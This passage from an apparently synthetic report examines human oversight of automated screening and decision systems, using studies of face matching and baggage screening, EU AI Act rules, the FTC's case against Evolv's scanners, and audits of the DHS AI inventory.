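The results for bombs were better in the same experiment. The aid flagged 75% of them, but the screeners found 90% to 93%. Even if they accepted all 48 true alarms, they must have found at least three in five of the bombs the aid missed. The bombs had recognisable parts and were not built into laptops. They appeared in 12% of the images, so screeners had far more reason to stay alert than at a checkpoint. Screeners with the aid did better than the aid alone, but the study had no unaided group, so it does not show whether the aid helped them.

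### How a label changes a face match

Officers who check passport photographs often see the computer's answer before deciding for themselves. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces, plus two easy celebrity pairs to identify people who hadn't understood the task. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that it showed different people to "absolutely certain" that it showed the same person.

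One group had no other information. The rest had a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they were told came from a computer or from a human. (The researchers had chosen the labels themselves, so that each pair had the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the other half.) After excluding people who failed the celebrity pairs, the researchers obtained these results:

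| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |

The last column matters most for detecting impostors. When pairs of different people were wrongly labeled "same person", volunteers accepted 25% of them as matches, about a third more than without a label. The effect was the same whether they thought the label came from a computer or a human, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces.

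The label might have stopped people from looking closely, or it might have changed how much resemblance they required. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. If $H$ is the share of same-person pairs judged "same" and $F$ the share of different-person pairs judged "same", then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

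where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The first number, $d'$, measures how well someone tells the two kinds of pair apart, and $c$ measures how much resemblance they demand before answering "same". With the "different" label, $d'$ was 1.38 and $c$ was 0.27. With the "same" label, $d'$ was 1.24, which was not clearly different, but $c$ fell to 0.05. The volunteers could still tell faces apart about equally well, but they required less resemblance when the label said "same".

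The average rating moved by only 0.39 of a point on the seven-point scale, so the volunteers didn't simply copy the label. They were members of the public with unlimited time, so border officers may behave differently. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same group, found that the algorithm had more influence when the faces were masked. As with the hidden bombs, people had more trouble judging the machine's answer when the task was hard.

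### Two seconds to decide

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public 78 pairs of faces each, for two, five or ten seconds per pair. Participants judged whether the faces matched, then received the answer of a simulated face recognition system and could change their own without seeing the faces again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

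Participants were right 65.3% of the time by themselves and 78.9% after they received the system's answer. They improved most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. They always remained well below the system's accuracy of 92.3%.

Most of the gap came from participants ignoring correct advice. The system was wrong about 7.7% of the pairs, while the participants' final answers were wrong for 21.1%. Even if they had accepted all of the system's mistakes, nearly two thirds of their wrong answers would have been on pairs it had judged correctly.

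Participants also showed automation bias. When the system was wrong, some of them abandoned a correct answer after seeing the system's, which lowered their accuracy overall. They did so in 33% of cases where they had first been guessing and 7% of cases where they had been "definitely" sure. Accuracy on these pairs fell by a larger proportion when participants had two or five seconds than when they had ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each time condition, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

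### When people and machines do better together

Suppose a person is right with probability $q$ and a machine with probability $r$, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the probability that the machine is right is

$$\frac{r(1-q)}{r(1-q) + q(1-r)}$$

In the face experiment, participants averaged 65.3% accuracy and the system 92.3%. By this calculation, the system would be right in 86% of disagreements, so a participant who overruled it would usually have been wrong. Even answers that participants called "definite" were right only 74% of the time, so the system would still be right in 81% of disagreements over those answers.

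Overriding the machine improves accuracy only in cases where the person is more likely to be right, which can happen even if the machine is better on average. An officer may notice that a passport photograph is printed on the wrong paper, or an experienced screener may recognise a detonator that the software misses. The person also has to know which cases these are. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* likewise states that for a team to outperform both its members, people must correct the system's errors and defer to it when they are wrong themselves.

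Accuracy depends on how judgments are combined as well as on who makes them. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a statistical formula combined independent judgments by people and algorithms, and did better than either alone. Such a formula can weight each judgment by the past accuracy of the person or algorithm that made it. In Hua and colleagues' own experiment, participants also judged the faces independently at first, but then decided for themselves how much weight to give the system, and they gave it too little.

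The simplest such formula at a baggage checkpoint is the one described earlier, which lets either the machine or the officer send a bag for a search. Alarm-only viewing rules this out because the officer sees only the bags the machine has flagged.

### Advice for a grid operator

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads and voltage problems on a power grid. Their paper, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), describes a pilot study in which one participant worked through seven scenarios in a replica control room, with and without the tool. The study's main purpose was to try out the testing method. The participant wore a heart monitor to measure mental effort, and a script recorded each action in the simulator.

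The participant took longer with the tool in four scenarios, almost twice as long in one of them. He was faster in the other three, but he solved at least one of those from memory. In most scenarios he trusted the written procedures more than the tool, which he often avoided using.

He had good reasons. The tool identified equipment by number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. The tool also too often recommended cutting off customers, which is a last resort. He solved every scenario without doing so. In two scenarios, however, his solution with the tool required less drastic changes to the grid, so some of its advice may have been useful.

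A test with one person can't show how grid operators in general respond to machine learning, and the tool was an early version trained on one model grid. The result is still useful to designers, because an operator who has 15 minutes to deal with some voltage problems may not have time to translate even a good recommendation.

### Air traffic controllers

In 2005, well before the current AI agents, Metzger and Parasuraman reported that air traffic controllers handled traffic better with a reliable aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. But when the aid failed to flag a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. They showed this automation bias even though looking for such conflicts is their job.

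Recent research with British controllers has relied more on observation and interviews. For *Trustworthy AI* (2025), researchers watched controllers at work and interviewed controllers and trainees about how they decide whom and what to trust. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how controllers continually judge the reliability of colleagues, institutions and tools. It recommends protecting controllers' expertise, training them in the strengths and limitations of AI agents, and monitoring the agents continuously. The advice is sensible, but interviews can't show how often a controller would catch an agent's wrong instruction.

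*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework to the agents themselves. An agent that passes may need fewer corrections, which would give its supervisor less practice at making them. To measure how well controllers supervise agents, researchers would have to insert wrong clearances into a simulation and record how many the controller stops before the simulated pilot acts on them.

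### What records would show

An operator could measure human control in daily use by recording how often people override the system, how long they take to decide and whether their overrides are correct. It would need all three figures, because each is ambiguous without the others.

A low override rate, like SMART's high acceptance rate, may reflect good recommendations or poor checking. A high override rate could mean careful supervision or a cry-wolf effect. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and staff override 40. If 30 of those overrides are correct and 10 are mistaken, the number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 30:

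$$50 - 30 + 10 = 30$$

If only 10 of the overrides are correct and 30 are mistaken, the number rises to 70. Supervision now does harm instead of helping, although the override rate is 4% in both cases. When all mistakes are equally serious, people improve the result only if more than half of their overrides are correct. When a missed bomb is much worse than a needless search, the operator has to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

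Decision times with an aid also need to be compared with times without one. In the 2025 experiment, screeners typically took a little over three seconds on images with bombs and found at least 90% of them, so quick decisions aren't necessarily careless. But if staff take ten seconds without an aid and one second with it, they have probably stopped checking. The average can hide this, so the records should show how often people approve something faster than they could have read it.

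The hardest part is finding the wrong recommendations that staff accepted, because there is no override to investigate. Threat image projection solves this for bag screening because the airport knows which X-ray images contain a fake threat. A grid company could insert bad recommendations into training exercises, and a face recognition operator could send volunteers through the checkpoint with other people's passports.

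No airport, grid or plant appears to have published override rates, decision times and the correctness of overrides together, so outsiders can't calculate how much its staff add. Only partial figures are available for some deployed systems, such as the share of SMART's recommendations that managers around Atlanta accepted, the share of automated airline booking matches that European officials rejected and the share of alerts that London station staff acknowledged.

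### The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

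Article 14 therefore covers several of the conditions for a real check, but it doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of alarms. It requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias but doesn't mention the cry-wolf effect, although ignored alarms were at least as serious a problem in the experiments with screeners.

For remote biometric identification, such as a search for wanted faces in a crowd, the Act also says nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, which are among the main uses of the technology. The requirement doesn't apply to systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates.

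The face-matching results suggest that requiring a second person to agree would prevent some false matches but also reject more correct ones. With a "same person" label, volunteers accepted 25% of the pairs that showed different people. Two volunteers judging independently would both accept about 6%. But they would see the same photographs and the same label, so their mistakes would overlap, and the figure would lie between 6% and 25%. Volunteers accepted 72% of the correct matches, and two judging independently would both accept about 52%.

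The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. A system that monitors water pressure to protect the network is an example. An ordinary electricity demand forecast may not count as a safety component, even if it determines the output of power stations, because its purpose is to match supply with demand rather than to protect equipment or people.

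Aircraft and airport security equipment come under separate EU laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to a baggage scanner or an autopilot. Instead, when the European Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight. EASA's proposals for AI in aviation are part of that process.

According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation to 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, high-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and for remote biometric identification the records must show who verified each match. The Act doesn't require operators to publish how often the people verifying matches rejected one or whether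 they were right.

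## How claims about AI control have been checked

Operators publish little about what their staff do, so outsiders mostly have to rely on sellers' and agencies' descriptions of these systems. A seller may overstate what the model does, an authority may call a system advisory although its default action decides most cases, or someone may label conventional software as AI. Regulators, campaigners and auditors have documented all three problems, though not always at airports or in infrastructure.

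### Evolv's walk-through scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

Metal detectors rely on the same physics. A changing magnetic field makes small currents flow in nearby metal, and sensors measure the field these currents create. A simple detector raises an alarm when the signal passes a threshold. Express also tries to distinguish weapons from harmless objects. If it raises an alarm, a screen shows the guard where on the body the suspect object seems to be, and the guard searches the person. Anyone who doesn't set off an alarm normally walks in, so the software, as with airport body scanners, in effect clears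 most people by itself, and the guard decides only about those it flags.

Evolv advertised that visitors could pass through its Express scanners without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets". In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company, alleging that it had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. According to the digital rights group EFF, the complaint called the difference between "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal.

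The complaint gave examples from schools, which made up half of Evolv's business. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of all harmless pupils set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would make about 500 needless checks every morning. At 20 seconds each, that is nearly three hours of staff time, which would leave little of the promised saving. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to find more knives, but acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some, cause more false alarms and might need extra staff.

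The FTC also challenged the company's evidence. Evolv had promoted a report by a sports security centre as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson, the complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences.

### What the settlement established

Evolv settled without a trial, and a magistrate judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, testing or its use of AI. Evolv must already have reliable evidence when it makes any claim on these subjects.

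Evolv also had to let some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. The offer excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more, or bought more after using their first ones for over 45 days. These schools had presumably had a better chance to judge the product. The order didn't require refunds of past payments.

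Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations of a missed knife, a 50% false alarm rate and an edited report, and no court ruled on them. The binding part of the case concerns what Evolv may say in future. Some evidence comes from customers, such as a school district in Rockford, Illinois, that had spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. NBC Chicago reported district data showing that the scanners had detected five knives but had repeatedly flagged harmless items such as laptops.

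### The New York subway trial

New York's police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. They reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms and 12 knives. They found no guns. The false alarm rate was therefore about 4.3%, and the positive predictive value was

$$\frac{12}{12+118} = 9\%$$

About one alarm in 11 led to a knife. The police didn't say how many of the knives were illegal. Some pocket knives are legal on the subway, so the share of alarms that revealed a crime may have been lower.

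The false alarm rate was much lower than the 50% alleged at the school, but the two figures are hard to compare because commuters and pupils carry different things and the scanners may have had different settings.

The absence of guns doesn't show whether the scanners would have detected one. If one passenger in 5,000 carried a gun, even a perfect detector would have had a 58% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The police figures also don't show how many knives the scanners missed.

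In March 2024, Evolv's chief executive told investors that the company didn't consider subways a good use of its product. A seller has little reason to invent a weakness, so a remark like this is more credible than a favourable one.

### Advisory in name

In one case outside transport and infrastructure, software's advice nearly always became the decision. In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. It calculated each person's group from answers to 24 questions. Officially the software only advised clerks, who could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group that investigated the system.

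The program's choice of group was the default, and changing it took effort. The clerks had little time to question the choice, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they did. This may explain the low override rate, though it could also mean that the program was usually right. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

No comparable outside check of an airport, air traffic service or power grid appears to be public. The nearest case is the automatic clearance of checked bags in the US, where the evidence comes from TSA's own descriptions.

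### What the Homeland Security inventory records

US federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA and the border agencies, published its 2025 inventory in January 2026 and updated it in July. An entry doesn't mean that AI acts by itself, because the CIO Council's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) uses a definition of AI that covers systems with any degree of autonomy, including none.

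Each entry in the DHS AI inventory gives the tool's stage of deployment, which the independent website DHS AI Explorer lists as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. The stage given isn't always right. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the January version listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. The same version listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as pre-deployment. In July DHS changed this to "deployed" and gave a start date of June 2025.

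An AI tool's stage of deployment matters because pilot projects are exempt from some safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the status of a tool that reads licence plates from "deployed" back to "pilot", gave no reason and deleted the information about how it managed the risks.

In the inventory, a use is also classed as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. In January DHS put 51 active uses in this category and 108 outside it, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Another 46 were of types the rules presume to be high-impact, but DHS had decided that they weren't. For most of these, it said the technology only supported a decision.

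This is the same claim as calling a system advisory, and the department that uses the software decides whether the claim is true. The decision matters because high-impact systems need testing, monitoring and other safeguards. A written reason that a tool "supports" staff doesn't show how often staff depart from its output, though some of the 46 may well be harmless search tools. In July Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity service for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguards it had previously described.

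For high-impact uses, agencies report on human involvement only indirectly, through items on staff training, fail-safes and whether people can appeal. These items don't record the default action or how often staff override the software. TSA's "Answer Engine", which FedScoop describes as a screening tool, was classified as high-impact in July, but DHS wrote that an appeal process was "not applicable".

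New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of the entries for contractor-built uses in an earlier DHS inventory included information about performance metrics. DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024) leaves out classified and sensitive uses, intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research, so a baggage algorithm that isn't listed may still use machine learning.

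### Software wrongly listed as AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked part of the first DHS inventory, from 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that DHS agencies had proposed 79 uses and the department had published 21. Two of the 21 concerned cybersecurity, and one of those wasn't AI.

The wrongly listed software, Automated Scoring and Feedback, helps CISA share reports of cyber threats. It gives each report one score for whether other sources support it and another for how confident the sender is. DHS had described the software as a predictive model. In July 2023, after the auditors had held interviews and requested documents, CISA staff told them that nobody had developed or implemented it as AI.

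The mistake got through because DHS's technology office relied on each agency to identify its own AI. The office's other safeguard, a review of computer purchases, didn't include checking whether a product was AI. When the office asked for revisions, some agencies didn't reply. Officials in the office defended the entry by saying that the software met the broad legal definition of AI, which includes systems "designed to act rationally". The disagreement was therefore partly about the definition, but GAO concluded that the error raised questions about the reliability of the whole inventory. GAO had examined only two entries, so its finding doesn't show that half of the others were wrong too.

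GAO also assessed the software that DHS had correctly labelled as AI, a tool that looks for personal information in threat reports and flags it for an analyst. DHS fully followed four of 11 recommended practices and partly followed five. It had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether they were reliable.

GAO made eight recommendations and has since recorded all of them as implemented. Guidance from October 2024 requires a named manager in each agency to consult technical staff about every entry and a DHS official to review the results, according to GAO's follow-up. CISA now also measures how often the personal information tool makes false detections. These are improvements, but the agencies still judge their own software first. GAO's account doesn't cover what happened to the wrongly listed entry. CISA described the scoring software on its own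 page of AI uses, and an archived DHS page, *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, still lists machine learning among the software's techniques.

In December 2023, GAO found that most agencies' AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate, including the one from DHS. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in DHS's January 2026 inventory. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) nevertheless argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have fallen short of even minimal transparency standards.

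Mislabelling also happens outside government. NERC found that some grid staff misidentified which of their tools used AI. Sellers benefit from calling their products AI because the term is fashionable, and broad definitions make the label easy to justify. A useful test is to ask what data the software learned from and whether different data would have changed its behaviour. If it didn't learn from data, it is conventional automation.

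### What each kind of evidence can establish

For the question of who or what acts, the public evidence ranks roughly as follows:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with access to staff and records | How the system works and how people use it | Anything outside the audit's scope or after its date |
| Approval record | Which version passed, and sometimes which human role it passed with | Whether operators use it that way |
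| Trial data | Alarms and staff responses in the trial's conditions | Missed threats, unless testers planted some |
| Procurement papers | What the buyer asked for and agreed to pay for | Whether the product works or anyone uses it |
| Company statement | What the seller claims | Whether the claim is true |

Audits are the strongest check because an auditor can compare the records with the system itself. GAO found an error in an official record that DHS had reviewed and published. But an audit depends on what the auditor can access, and in that case the decisive evidence came from interviews with CISA staff.

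The best kind of evidence depends on the question. A trial with planted weapons measures a scanner's detection rate better than an audit of documents does. A contract can be good evidence of a human role if it specifies one, but agencies sometimes buy products that they later use differently or not at all. Company statements can be accurate, and for the learned controller at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa's figures are nearly all the available evidence. Such statements are more credible when the company is specific, admits weaknesses or provides data that others can check.

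### Checking one claim

At Frankfurt Airport, software checks cabin bags for prohibited items, and according to a trade report, on-site staff make the final decisions. Answering the three questions from the beginning of this report would require different documents.

*Is the deciding part a learned model?* A technical description from the supplier would show this. ECAC's list of approved products identifies algorithms by version number, but that doesn't show whether an algorithm learned from data.

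*What is the default action?* The ECAC entry would also name the concept of operations under which the product passed. The airport's or police's operating instructions would show whether officers view every image or only those with an alarm, and therefore whether "final decisions" refers to every bag or only the flagged ones.

To find out who can stop the software in the time available, a reviewer can check the instructions, which should specify who may overrule it and how long they have for each image. Logs would show how often officers overrule it, and tests with planted items would show how often they are right.

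Of these documents, only ECAC's list is public. An outsider can therefore learn which arrangements are allowed, but not which one Frankfurt uses.

### What can stay secret

Secrecy is justified for details that would help someone evade or attack a system, such as the smallest quantity of explosive that triggers an alarm, detection rates for particular threats, the names on watchlists and the settings that protect a power grid.

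Details of the human role are usually less sensitive. An agency could publish whether a machine-learning model makes the decision, what happens if nobody responds, whether a person sees the cases that the software clears, and who has the authority to stop the software. It could also publish yearly national totals of alarms and overrides, which nobody could use to find the weakest airport.

Knowing that no officer looks at unflagged bags would help an attacker, since he would have to deceive only the software, but he would still need to know what the software misses. Authorities have also published such facts already. EU law permits officers to view only the bags that the software flags, and TSA has disclosed that its machines clear most hold bags by themselves.
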